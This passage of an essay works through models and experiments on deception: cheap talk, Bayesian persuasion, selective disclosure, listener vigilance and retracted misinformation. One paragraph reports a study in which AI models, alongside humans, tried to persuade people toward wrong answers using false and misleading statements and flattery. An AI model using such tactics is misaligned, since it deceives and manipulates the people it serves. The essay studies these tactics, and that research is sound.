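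A commenter on the essay objects that deception can work even on people who know exactly how common it is. Suppose 49% of people are good and always tell the truth, 49% are evil and always tell the truth, and 2% are evil and lie. You ask a stranger whether they are good, and they say yes. The probability that they are good rises from 49% to 96%, so if the stranger is an evil liar, you have been fooled even though you knew these proportions. This is consistent with the general result, because such liars are rare and the answer is usually right.

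The example also shows that the verdict depends on how the modeller divides the states. If the states are "good" and "evil", the liar's answer cuts the probability of the truth from 51% to 4%. If "evil liar" is a separate state, its probability rises from 2% to 4%, and the log score improves. To capture the harm, the states should describe what the listener wants to know, which here is whether to trust the stranger.

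### Lying and deceiving in games

Sobel's distinction between lying and deception helps with habitual deceivers. A message is a lie if it has an accepted meaning and the true state falls outside that meaning. It is the whole truth if its meaning picks out the true state exactly. If Alex ate all four, "Alex ate some" is true but not the whole truth. Neither definition depends on what the listener believes, whereas deception depends on how the listener's beliefs compare with those another message would have produced.

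A speaker can therefore lie without deceiving anyone. For example, a seller may exaggerate to buyers who all discount the exaggeration, which people sometimes call puffery. A listener who ignores the speaker altogether cannot be deceived by anything the speaker says.

Under Sobel's definition, the flatmate who always covers for Alex can also count as deceptive, even when the listener is fully informed. This depends on what the listener would have believed on hearing "all". Bayes' rule doesn't determine that belief, because this flatmate never says "all" and the formula would divide by zero. Saying "some" was deceptive if the listener would have believed "all", since a better message was then available, but not if the listener would have treated "all" as just another way of saying "some". The listener seems more likely to have believed it, since a flatmate who protects Alex has no reason to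 accuse Alex falsely.

### Cheap talk

Economists usually assume that the listener understands the speaker's strategy, and ask how much a self-interested speaker will then reveal. They look for equilibria in which that strategy is also the speaker's best response to the listener's. In cheap talk, the choice of message doesn't directly affect the speaker's payoff, and the listener can't check whether the message is true. Little shows that no message can persuade if the speaker wants the listener to do more of something whatever the facts. Every such speaker would choose the most persuasive message, so it would carry no information.

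Communication is possible when the two sides' interests partly agree. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, prove that the sender then in effect reports only a range that contains the true value. Suppose a car's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer wants to estimate it accurately, and the seller wants the estimate to be 0.1 too high. If losses grow as the square of the error, the seller in the most informative equilibrium says "low" when quality is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The buyer then estimates 0.15 or 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A seller whose car has a quality of exactly 0.3 would like an estimate of 0.4, and is indifferent between the two messages because both estimates miss that by 0.25.

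The buyer's average squared error falls from 0.083 to 0.031. But if the car's quality is 0.32, the buyer's estimate is 0.65, further from the truth than the 0.5 they would have guessed without hearing anything. Sobel says that in cases like this, a rational receiver is not deceived "on average" but sometimes makes a worse decision. The buyer knows this will happen, but could avoid it only by ignoring the seller and losing the information too.

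### Bayesian persuasion

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) models a sender who can't lie or hide results but can choose which investigation to run. In one example, a prosecutor and a judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor's best investigation always points to guilt if the defendant is guilty, and does so three times in seven if the defendant is innocent. A result that points to guilt therefore raises the probability of guilt to exactly 50%, which is enough to convict. The judge convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

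The investigation improves the judge's log score by 0.20 nats on average, but it doesn't improve the judge's decisions. The verdicts are right 70% of the time, the same as if the judge had acquitted everyone, because half of the convicted defendants are innocent. A speaker can thus get what they want from a fully informed listener even as the listener becomes more accurate, and a score based on average accuracy would not reveal a problem.

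### What silence reveals

A third group of models covers speakers who can withhold facts but can't misstate them, such as firms subject to truth-in-advertising laws. The standard argument is that listeners can infer bad news from silence. Suppose a seller knows a product's quality, a whole number from 1 to 5, and can prove it at no cost. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would assume an average quality of 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would do better to reveal it. Buyers would then assume that silent sellers had an average quality of 2, so sellers with a 3 would reveal theirs, followed by those with a 2. In the end, buyers correctly take silence to mean a 1.

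In the example of the tablet that causes nausea, L1 took silence about nausea as a good sign because it assumed that the writer wanted to inform. If the writer is instead the manufacturer and could easily have proved that the tablet causes no nausea, silence should worry the reader.

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the argument with 324 people over 45 rounds. Senders saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could report it truthfully or say nothing. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was higher. About 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 reported it, but only 44.5% of those with a 2 did. Receivers who got no feedback guessed about 2.2 or 2.3 on average when the sender stayed silent, so a sender with a 2 did better by hiding it.

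The researchers also asked senders and receivers what they thought the other side was doing. Senders were right on average about receivers' guesses, but receivers had the wrong model of the speaker. They knew that senders almost never reported a 1, but underestimated how often senders reported a 2 or 3, and so overestimated the chance that a hidden number was a 2 or 3. Many people who shrewdly hid low numbers as senders were still too trusting as receivers.

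The mistake was hard to correct. When Jin and colleagues raised the stakes tenfold in an extra round, receivers lost about the same share of their possible earnings. Showing them how often senders had reported each number didn't significantly change their guesses either. But telling them the true number after every round eventually brought behaviour close to the theory's prediction. Readers rarely get such feedback about what a text has left out.

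Guessing too high after silence cost receivers money, but their guesses were still more accurate on average than they would have been with no information. With no information, their best estimate would have been 3, and silence moved their guesses down towards the truth, but not far enough. Like L1 at an alpha of 1, they gained less than they could have.

### Do listeners need the right prior?

The general result assumes that the listener has the right prior and the right model of the speaker, but the model of the speaker matters more. If the listener knows the speaker's strategy but has the wrong prior, the average gain in log score is the mutual information plus the divergence between how often each utterance occurs and how often the listener expected it. The gain is larger because there is more to correct. For example, someone who gives "all four" a prior of 0.8 and every other state 0.05,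 when all five are equally common, gains 0.64 nats from the flatmate who always covers for Alex, compared with 0.50 for someone with the right prior. This holds as long as the prior doesn't rule out anything that actually happens.

This holds for the log score but not always for the Brier score. Suppose a product is never defective, but a shopper gives a defect a probability of 0.2. A reviewer says whether the product is defective and is right 60% of the time, which the shopper knows. On average, the review slightly worsens the shopper's Brier score, from 0.080 to 0.084, because false alarms raise it more than correct reports lower it. In RSA, a wrong prior can also do harm indirectly, since the listener uses a prior to work out what the speaker would say.

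Economists have studied persuasion without a common prior. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016), the sender and receiver start from different beliefs. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025), the prosecutor is a newcomer who, unlike the judge, doesn't know how many defendants are guilty.

People respond to what they know about a speaker's strategy. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) reports an experiment in which senders announced how they would choose messages, and the experimenters varied how likely senders were to be held to the announcement. Receivers relied more on the announced strategy when it was more binding, as they should. But the paper also cites several cheap-talk experiments in which receivers were too trusting. Outside the laboratory, few speakers announce a strategy.

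Consumer law faces a similar choice of reference reader. The US Federal Trade Commission judges deception by its effect on a consumer who acts reasonably. Sobel points out that a reasonable consumer might take claims literally, be fully rational, or fall somewhere in between, and that what counts as deceptive depends on which of these is assumed. A modeller could use a reference reader who knows how writers of that kind of text usually behave but knows nothing about this particular writer. Misleading people more often would then not make a writer count as less deceptive, unless the practice became common enough to change what readers expect from everyone.

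## Credulous and vigilant listeners

A listener who knows exactly how often the flatmate covers for Alex is hard to mislead, but few people know that much about anyone. A vigilant listener assumes only that the speaker may have goals other than informing, and infers the speaker's motive and the facts together.

Suppose the listener thinks the flatmate is equally likely to be informative or protective. An informative flatmate behaves like S1 with an alpha of 1, and a protective one says "some" unless Alex ate nothing. If Alex ate all four cookies, the informative flatmate says "some" 20% of the time and the protective one always does, so the listener expects "some" 60% of the time. After hearing "some", the listener gives a probability of 0.6 ÷ 3.6, or 17%, to Alex having eaten all four, compared with 6% for the credulous L1. The probability that the flatmate is protective also rises from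 50% to 56%.

From then on, news about either the facts or the flatmate's motive changes the listener's view of the other. If the listener finds an empty plate in the kitchen, the probability that the flatmate is protective rises to 83%, but if a cookie is left, it returns to 50%. If the listener hears that the flatmate had promised to protect Alex, the probability of "all four" rises to 25%.

Some remarks make sense only to a listener who considers the speaker's motives. *Relevance in Cooperation and Conflict*, a game-theoretic account of conversation, gives the example of answering "Where are you going?" with "Out." A listener who assumed full cooperation could conclude only that the speaker didn't know where they were going, but one who considers motives understands that the speaker doesn't want to say.

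Joint inference can also leave a listener uncertain no matter how many messages arrive. Suppose a good reviewer praises a product 80% of the time if it works and 20% of the time if it doesn't, while a bad reviewer, who wants people to choose wrongly, does the reverse. After thousands of posts, 80% of them favourable, a reader knows that either the reviewer is good and the product works, or the reviewer is bad and it doesn't, but more posts won't help the reader tell which. If readers initially thought the product equally likely to work or not, one who was 90% sure that the reviewer was good ends up 90% sure that the product works, and one who was 30% sure ends up 30% sure. *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023) shows that such lasting disagreement can arise in a cheap-talk equilibrium, even when receivers can fact-check.

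### How an incentive explains away a recommendation

Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, extend RSA to speakers who are partly selfish. Their speaker gives advice about an action a, such as signing up for a credit card. The action is worth R_L(a) to the listener and R_S(a) to the speaker, and the speaker cares about a mixture of the two:

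R(a) = λ × R_L(a) + (1 − λ) × R_S(a)

Here λ stands for the speaker's benevolence. At 1 the speaker cares only about the listener, and at 0 only about themselves. The speaker then chooses an utterance u by what a naive listener would do after hearing it:

P(u | R_S, R_L, λ) ∝ exp(β × Σ R(a) × π(a | u))

π(a | u) is the probability that the naive listener takes action a after hearing u, the sum runs over the possible actions, and β plays the same role as alpha. The vigilant listener applies Bayes' rule to this speaker:

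P(R_L | u) ∝ Σ P(u | R_S, R_L, λ) × P(R_S) × P(R_L) × P(λ)

This sum runs over the speaker's possible rewards and degrees of benevolence. A listener who knows both can leave it out.

Suppose one of two cards is worth 1 to you and the other is worth 0, and each is equally likely to be the better one. An adviser recommends card A, and may get a bonus worth 1 if you choose it. If β is 4 and the adviser expects you to follow any recommendation, the probability that card A is better for you is as follows.

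| Adviser's benevolence (λ) | No bonus | Large bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

An adviser might recommend card A because it is better for you or because they earn a bonus for it. Once you know about the bonus, the recommendation is weaker evidence that the card is better for you, an effect called explaining away. The bonus hardly matters if the adviser has a benevolence of 0.9, since they would seldom recommend the worse card to earn it. If the adviser has a benevolence of 0, you learn nothing from their advice, with or without a bonus.

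### Do people discount advice in this way?

Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths tested the model more thoroughly in a later paper, *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*. In its first experiment, 626 Americans each read about a credit card, a house or a medical prescription. In the credit card version, someone who had done "a lot of research" recommended the DoubleCash card. This adviser was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and stood to get a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. For each of the 16 combinations, participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the card was a much better choice for them than other cards. They also rated how much each adviser cared about them and how good it would be to get each bonus, and the researchers used these last two sets of ratings as inputs to the model.

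People trusted the recommendation less as the bonus grew, and the bonus mattered less when the adviser was someone close. The model's predictions correlated with people's average answers over the 16 combinations at 0.96 for the credit card, 0.94 for the house and 0.99 for the prescription.

A much simpler rule did as well as the Bayesian model. It subtracts the size of the incentive from the adviser's benevolence, without modeling what the adviser would say. With three adjustable parameters each, the rule explained 31.9% of the variance in individual answers and the Bayesian model explained 31.7%. The Bayesian model was better only at predicting how much a bigger bonus would lower trust in each adviser.

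The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with 555 people, in which the adviser's gain was also good news for the listener. In the referral version, the adviser and the listener split the bonus equally. In the house version, high commissions were attached to good houses that the owners had to sell quickly at a steep discount, and in the medical version, drug companies paid doctors according to their past success with patients. Trust now rose with the incentive. The Bayesian model's correlation with the average answers was 0.96 in all three scenarios, while the simple rule's correlations were negative, between −0.21 and −0.59. If the rule added the incentive instead of subtracting it, it would fit this experiment but no longer fit the first.

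This shows that people don't discount every adviser who has something to gain. It is weaker evidence that they reason about what the adviser would say. Someone who signs up for a card with a $1,000 shared bonus gets $500, which makes the card a better choice no matter who recommends it. In the model, too, part of the effect comes from the prior. If the correlation between the two parties' rewards is 0.6, a large reward for the adviser raises the chance that the card is good from 50% to 80% before the adviser speaks. The researchers also explained the shared rewards to participants, corrected those who misunderstood, and excluded 83 who still misunderstood.

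As with Goodman and Stuhlmüller's stories about Laura, the model fits individual participants less well than it fits averages across participants. The mean correlation for a single participant was 0.60 in the first experiment and 0.41 in the second.

### When weak evidence backfires

In the 2024 paper's smaller experiment, with 77 people, a stranger's recommendation sometimes left participants thinking the card was slightly worse than others. The paper's simulations didn't cover this, since their most suspicious listener merely ignores the speaker. But a vigilant listener can have good reason to shift their beliefs away from what the speaker wants them to think.

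Suppose a hotel has three guest reviews, each equally likely to give any rating from one to five stars, and the owner shows you one with four stars. Before seeing it, you would expect the three to average 3. If the owner picked the review at random, you should now expect an average of 3.33. If the owner picked the best one, neither of the others can have more than four stars, and the expected average falls to 2.86. In that case, only a five-star review would have raised the expected average above 3, to 3.52.

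Weak evidence for a claim can backfire and make listeners believe the claim less, which psychologists call the weak evidence effect. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) predict that this should happen only when listeners expect the speaker to be persuading them, and so to have chosen the strongest evidence available. In their test, a game called the Stick Contest, a contestant reveals a stick to persuade a judge that a hidden set of sticks is long or short on average. As predicted, whether weak evidence backfired depended on what people expected of the contestant.

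Because of this effect, a distance score with a vigilant reference reader can rate a speaker as misleading for showing representative evidence. If all three of the hotel's reviews gave four stars, the owner showed you a representative review and had no better one to show. Yet your estimate moved from 3 to 2.86, further from the true average of 4.

### Selective truths

The hotel owner said nothing false and only chose what to show. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this kind of choice, in which senders picked which verifiable evidence to disclose from a larger pool. Behaviour matched the theory's main qualitative predictions, and the results suggested that selection was a more important distortion than concealment.

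*A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) models how a listener might deal with a speaker who chooses which true facts to report. In the paper's example, an investigator funded by a drug company truthfully reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not.

A small version of the problem shows how credulous and vigilant listeners differ. Four patients took the drug, and any number from zero to four is equally likely to have improved. The investigator can say "some improved", "most improved", "some did not improve" or "most did not improve", as long as it is true. An informative investigator chooses as S1 does with an alpha of 1. A promotional investigator always makes the true statement that would lead a literal listener to expect the most improvements. Now suppose the investigator says "some improved".

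| Patients who improved | Credulous listener | Listener who thinks promotion is 50% likely | Listener who is certain of promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Expected number | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

If only one patient improved, the credulous listener ends up slightly further from the truth, since its probability for that outcome drops from 0.20 to 0.19. The vigilant listeners do much better because they notice that the investigator didn't say "most improved", which someone promoting the drug would have said if it were true.

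In Fang and colleagues' model, credulous listeners learn quickly from cooperative speakers but are very easy to persuade. Vigilant listeners learn more slowly but recover the truth more accurately, even from speakers who only want to persuade. The four-patient example shows a similar pattern. An informative investigator's statement improves the credulous listener's log score by 0.57 on average and the unsure listener's by 0.46. A promotional investigator's statement improves the credulous listener's score by 0.52 on average and the unsure listener's by 0.86.

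Caution therefore hurts the listener a little when the speaker is honest and helps a lot when the speaker is promotional. But a listener who is certain the speaker is promotional does badly with an honest investigator. An informative investigator whose four patients all improved says "some improved" a third of the time, and this listener then assigns the truth zero probability.

### Do people notice what a speaker leaves out?

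Fang and colleagues' 2025 results describe simulated listeners, and real ones may be less careful. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Oktar and colleagues, 2026) studies how well language models resist bad advice. It cites *Selective truths* (Fang and colleagues, 2026) as finding that listeners lack vigilance towards pragmatic inferences that speakers can exploit. This seems to conflict with another finding cited in the same sentence, that people discount advice much as a rational model would.

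The two findings may concern different skills. Participants in the credit card study read the exact size of the bonus, saw it change from one question to the next, and only had to decide how far to trust an explicit recommendation. A listener who hears that some patients improved has to think of the investigator's motive unprompted, then work out which statements the investigator avoided. People could be good at discounting a salesperson's recommendation and still not notice that the investigator avoided saying "most".

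Other experiments suggest that noticing is the harder part. In *The Artful Dodger*, Rogers and Norton report four studies in which speakers avoided a question by answering a similar one. Listeners sometimes missed the switch, and when they missed it, they thought no worse of the speaker. Rogers and Norton suggest that listeners are usually judging what the speaker is like, not checking whether the speaker has answered the question. Jin and colleagues' receivers did know that silent senders had a motive to hide low numbers, but they misjudged which numbers were being hidden.

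Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026) tested the skill more directly in *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*. Participants guessed the size and position of a hidden rectangle from clues given by a helpful provider, one who chose at random, or one of two misleading providers who weren't allowed to lie. A helpful provider might mark two opposite corners, while a misleading one might mark two points that are close together but still inside the rectangle. The researchers report limits in how well people reason about random and deliberately misleading evidence.

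On this evidence, a vigilant listener is a reasonable model of someone reading an advertisement or sales pitch, where the motive is obvious. When the author has no apparent stake, the credulous listener is probably a better model of most readers, and selective truths should mislead them about as badly as that model predicts.

### How speakers choose what to hide

Speakers who want to mislead have to guess how suspicious their listener is. In *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying*, Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues distinguish three ways to conceal the truth: lying, misleading by encouraging a false conclusion, and saying little or nothing relevant. In their two studies, senders took the receiver's likely suspicion into account. When lying isn't an option, people will give informative but misleading clues to someone who expects cooperation, but they overwhelmingly prefer to be uninformative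 with someone who doesn't.

This makes sense if a misleading clue works only on someone who takes it as helpful. A suspicious receiver may recognize that the clue is misleading and learn something from it, whereas any receiver learns little from a vague answer. If so, paltering should also be most common where readers are most trusting, and a score computed with the same moderate suspicion everywhere would understate the harm where it is greatest.

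People also adapt their lies. Oey, Schachner and Vul (2023) model lying with RSA's recursive reasoning, but treat the speaker and listener as opponents. They found that people fitted their lies to what the audience would believe, even when the audience's beliefs differed from their own. *People use theory of mind to craft lies exploiting audience desires* (Berke, Sterling and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to what the audience wants.

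Speakers who are free to lie don't seem to rely on misleading truths alone. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) analysed conversations in which a human or an AI model tried to persuade someone to choose a wrong answer. False statements were more common than misleading ones (49% compared with 37% for human persuaders). Only 51 of 3,563 conversations (1.4%) contained misleading statements without any false ones. The researchers note that misleading statements are especially hard to identify, so the true share may be higher.

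In one of their analyses, misleading statements were associated with 58% higher odds of success, even after accounting for the persuader's other tactics. In another, only flattery was associated with success. Neither analysis shows what caused the success. *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts* (Allen, Tohidi and colleagues, 2025) compared lying with selecting facts in a randomized experiment, using messages written by language models, and found that lying gave no advantage. A speaker who has to worry about fact-checkers therefore loses little by sticking to selected facts.

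### Vigilance or a default of trust

Researchers disagree about how suspicious people normally are. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber et al., 2010) argues that people need mechanisms for checking what others tell them, mainly because a speaker's interests rarely match the listener's exactly, so the speaker sometimes benefits from misleading the listener. Without some vigilance, listeners would lose too much for listening to be worthwhile.

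The communication researcher Timothy Levine defends the opposite starting point in truth-default theory, which holds that people normally believe what they hear without considering whether it might be deceptive. They become suspicious only when something triggers it, such as an obvious motive to lie, an inconsistent story or a warning from someone else. Levine argues that this default serves people well because most communication is honest, even though it leaves them vulnerable to occasional deception.

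The philosopher Joseph Shieber is also sceptical of vigilance, and his *An Idle and Most False Imposition* links its failure to a contrast between seeking truth and seeking status. This is consistent with the behaviour of Rogers and Norton's listeners, who were too busy judging the speaker to notice the dodge.

The credit card experiments can't settle the dispute. Every participant read about the bonuses, and a stated bonus is the kind of trigger Levine has in mind, so both theories predict that people will discount the advice. A better test would give the adviser a motive that participants could infer but weren't told about. If people are vigilant by default, they should still discount the advice.

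In a listener model, the theories differ in how many listeners consider the speaker's motive at all. Suppose 30% of those who hear the flatmate think there is a 50% chance that the flatmate is protecting Alex, and the rest never consider it. If Alex ate all four cookies, "some" lowers the log score by 0.18 for the suspicious listeners and by 1.16 for the others, or 0.87 on average. Levine's theory implies that few listeners consider the motive, so the more accurate it is, the closer the average will be to the credulous listeners' score.

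### How suspicion changes the score

The table shows how the same four words affect listeners who differ only in how likely they think the flatmate is to be protective.

| Probability that the flatmate is protective | Listener's probability for four | Change in log score if Alex ate four | Change in log score if Alex ate three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | −1.16 | +0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | −0.62 | +0.40 |
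| 0.5 | 0.17 | −0.18 | +0.33 |
| 1 | 0.25 | +0.22 | +0.22 |

When Alex ate everything, the remark does no harm if the listener's suspicion is above about 69%, although it is no more honest than in the first row. A score based on the vigilant listener would therefore penalize writers with a bad reputation less, just as a score based on a fully informed listener penalizes habitual deceivers less. It would also give honest writers less credit, because a suspicious listener learns less from "some" when Alex did leave a cookie.

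The right listener depends on what the score is for. To estimate how much false belief a text causes, the modeller should use its readers' actual level of suspicion, preferably from a survey that asks what they think the writer wants. To judge how misleading the text itself is, the modeller should use the credulous listener, which shows what someone would believe if they took the text as a sincere attempt to inform. Palterers exploit that same trust. If the modeller instead uses a listener who knows how writers of that kind of text usually behave, they should compare only texts of the same kind. Otherwise an advertisement will score as less misleading than a news report containing the same sentence, only because readers trust advertisements less.

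Even a score that starts from a credulous listener should count suspicion that the text itself creates. Suppose an adviser with a benevolence of 0.5 recommends card A to earn a bonus, although card B is better for you. The advice lowers your log score by 1.43 if you assume there is no bonus, but by only 0.39 if the adviser tells you about it. The disclosure makes the text more honest by adding a relevant fact. To count this improvement, the model has to let the listener's trust change in response to what the text discloses.

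## Retracted misinformation that keeps its influence

A retracted claim often continues to influence the reasoning of readers who believed it, even after they learn that it was wrong. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. The readers' beliefs should instead return to roughly what they were before they read the claim.

In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Johnson and Seifert (1994) demonstrated the continued influence of retracted misinformation with a story about a warehouse fire. An early report of the work, *Memory and Discredited Information* (1992), gives the details. Sixty-four students read 13 short messages about the investigation, one to a page, and could not turn back. Most of them read in message 5 that a closet had held cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders. They then read a correction saying that the closet had been empty, which one group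 received immediately, as message 6, and another as message 12. A control group read from the start that the closet was empty.

The students later answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions. Those who read the late correction gave an average of 3.5 answers consistent with carelessly stored paint and gas, compared with 4.0 for those who read the immediate correction and 1.3 for the control group. Forgetting can't explain the higher averages in the correction groups, since everyone in the late group and 91% of the immediate group recalled the correction.

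### Two explanations based on memory

Students who read the correction immediately after the claim had almost no time to draw conclusions from the paint and gas, yet the claim influenced them as much as it influenced students who read the correction later. This is evidence against the explanation researchers first suspected, that people draw conclusions from a claim before they read the correction and then fail to find and revise all of them.

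Psychologists now mostly discuss two other explanations, which could both be true. According to the retrieval-failure account, the claim and the correction both stay in memory, and the claim comes to mind more easily. According to the model-updating account, people build a mental picture of the event and don't fully revise it, because removing the claim would leave a gap. Without the paint and gas, nothing in the story explains the explosions.

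Two further experiments in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) suggest that the gap matters. In one, some students read that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders. Most remembered this, but having the idea in memory was not enough to give it the same influence. These students gave only 1.1 answers involving such materials, compared with 3.4 from students who had read about the closet and then the correction.

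In the other experiment, students who read only that the closet had been empty gave an average of 4.1 answers blaming the paint and gas, almost as many as students who read no correction (4.3). When the messages also mentioned petrol-soaked rags found in suspicious circumstances, the average fell to 2.6. Students who read about the rags but never about the paint gave 2.1. A correction worked much better when it came with another cause.

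### Two witnesses who disagree

*The rational continued influence of misinformation* (Desai, Madsen and Pilditch, 2020) argues that a reader usually has no guarantee that a retraction is right. The reader has received two contradictory testimonies, one after the other, from sources that may each be unreliable. If we instead assume that a retraction simply cancels a claim, the claim's continued influence looks like a failure of Bayesian updating.

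It is easiest to see how this works with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each testimony multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the testimony would be if the claim were true and if it were false:

posterior odds = prior odds × [P(claim | true) ÷ P(claim | false)] × [P(retraction | claim, true) ÷ P(retraction | claim, false)]

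Suppose a reader thinks the probability that there was paint in the closet is 0.20, which is odds of 0.25. A newspaper then reports that there was paint. The reader thinks such a report would appear 80% of the time if there was paint and 30% of the time if there wasn't, a ratio of 2.67. Multiplying the odds by this ratio raises them to 0.67, which is a probability of 0.40.

The newspaper then retracts the report. The reader thinks it would do so 60% of the time if the report was false and 30% of the time if it was true, perhaps because the warehouse's owner threatened to sue. The likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, so the odds fall to 0.33 and the probability to 0.25. The reader has updated correctly and still believes the claim more than before reading the report.

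The retraction would need a ratio of 0.375 to cancel the claim exactly. If the newspaper retracted true reports only 10% of the time, the probability would fall to 0.10, below where it began. The model therefore predicts continued influence only when the claim is stronger evidence than the retraction.

### How much of the effect does this explain?

Desai and colleagues tested the account with 101 people. As a group, the participants accepted the assumptions that make continued influence rational, showed the usual effect, and lowered their opinion of sources that contradicted each other or themselves. But "very few" individuals could carry out the full update the model requires.

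*Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation* (Madsen, Desai and Pilditch, 2019), an earlier conference paper also based on 101 people, shows a more awkward mismatch between the model and people's answers. Participants read four news stories, then rated conclusions that depended on a retracted claim. They agreed with these conclusions more than a control group did, which is the continued influence effect. They also estimated directly how likely the claim was, for example that a driver had been drunk or speeding. The model predicted that these estimates would stay above the prior, but they fell below it. Madsen and colleagues conclude that people should have kept relying on the claim but didn't.

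The model's prior is doubtful. The researchers worked backwards to it from the control group's answers, as if that group had read one report supporting the claim, but according to the paper, the group had read only circumstantial information.

The model roughly fits the average answers to indirect questions, but it fails for direct ones and describes the reasoning of few individuals. These results don't establish what percentage of the effect the model explains. Answers to the two kinds of question also differed in the warehouse experiments. In the 1993 experiment with the shop, about 65% of students referred to the paint and gas at least once without noting any correction, but only 13% named them when asked directly what was responsible for the fire.

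*The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction* (Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado, 2025) found no continued influence in a case where the model predicts little, because conflicting claims from two equally reliable sources should roughly cancel out. In the experiment, 200 Americans read that a prosecutor had accused a politician of taking a bribe, and then that a different prosecutor had denied it. Belief in the bribe rose by 7 to 9 points after the accusation and returned to within 3 points of its starting level after the denial, whether or not the politician belonged to the reader's own party.

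Sanna and colleagues built a separate model for each participant from that person's own probabilities. The models' predictions correlated moderately with people's actual beliefs, at 0.51. The missing effect is weaker evidence than it looks, because this experiment could easily have missed a small effect. If a quarter of the claim's effect survived the retraction, as in the newspaper example, only 2 points of an 8-point rise would remain.

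The bribe also didn't explain anything else in the story, so removing it left no gap. *Did he or didn't he* (2025) offers a similar reason why findings on retracted claims about a person's character are mixed. Such claims may keep their influence only when they fit with what else people have read about that person.

### Discrediting the source

If readers weigh a claim by its source, discrediting the source should weaken the claim even if nobody denies it. Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, with 292 people and five invented news articles. In one article, a researcher recommended a blood pressure drug for menopause symptoms. A gynaecologist then called the claim false, revealed that the drug's manufacturer funded the researcher, or did both. Participants answered questions such as whether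 health insurance should cover the drug.

| What followed the false claim | Average reliance on it (0 to 10) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.87 |
| Discrediting the source | 5.17 |
| Correction | 4.62 |
| Both | 4.17 |
| Control article without the claim | 4.11 |

The correction removed about 82% of the claim's effect, discrediting the source removed 62%, and the two together removed nearly all of it. In a second experiment with 564 people, discrediting worked for magazines and other outlets as well as for individuals. It also made people less inclined to believe new claims from the same source, as expected if they had concluded it was unreliable.

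The combined result fits the two-testimony model less well. If we treat the ratings as probabilities, so that 4.11 means 41%, the correction alone multiplied the odds by about 0.39. The same correction should have lowered the rating of readers who already distrusted the researcher from 5.17 to about 2.95, well below the control level, but their rating fell only to 4.17. Ecker and colleagues suggest that people avoid the ends of rating scales. Another possible reason is that the gynaecologist always told readers to disregard the claim, and someone who does so returns to their original belief and doesn't go below it.

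In other experiments, Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2025) varied the credibility of both the person who made a claim and the person who retracted it. They point out that continued influence is rational if the retractor is less credible than the original source, but not if the retractor is at least as credible. They found that a credible original source strengthened the continued influence and a credible retractor weakened it, by similar amounts. Some influence remained even when the original source had low credibility.

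It can also matter when readers learn about the source. In *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026), 435 people read that a pharmaceutical company had killed fish by dumping chemicals in a river, and then that there was no evidence of this. The sources were journalists with a good record or bloggers with a bad one. If readers learned about a source just before its statement, its credibility affected how much they still blamed the company 45 minutes later. Credibility made no difference if they learned about the source only after reading the statement and answering questions on the story.

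A Bayesian listener would reach the same belief in either order, so this result departs from the source model. It supports the model-updating account, since the description of the source came too late to shape the reader's picture of the event. In the drug experiment, the discrediting also came after the claim, but it worked. Two differences may explain this. The gynaecologist connected the researcher's funding to that particular claim and told readers to disregard it, whereas readers had to connect the bloggers' descriptions to their claims themselves. Readers in the drug experiment were also tested much sooner.

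### False stories and false numbers

The source model depends on people doubting the retraction. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, removed that doubt as far as an experiment can. Their 1,500 participants estimated what percentage of analysts had rated an invented company positively, knowing that every percentage was equally likely. They then read or watched one analyst's verdict, which had a 50% chance of being about a different company. In half of the cases, the experimenters then told them that the verdict was about a different company.

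Information about another company has a likelihood ratio of 1, however reliable the analyst is, so the estimate should return to 50%. When the analyst had only called the company good or bad, which the researchers treat as minimal quantitative information, estimates stayed 1.3 points away from 50 in the direction of that verdict. When the analyst had also given a description, for example of the company's exceptional leaders, estimates stayed 4.2 points away. In four follow-up experiments, the remaining shift was between −0.1 and 1.0 points after a verdict alone and between 2.3 and 4.3 points after a verdict with a description.

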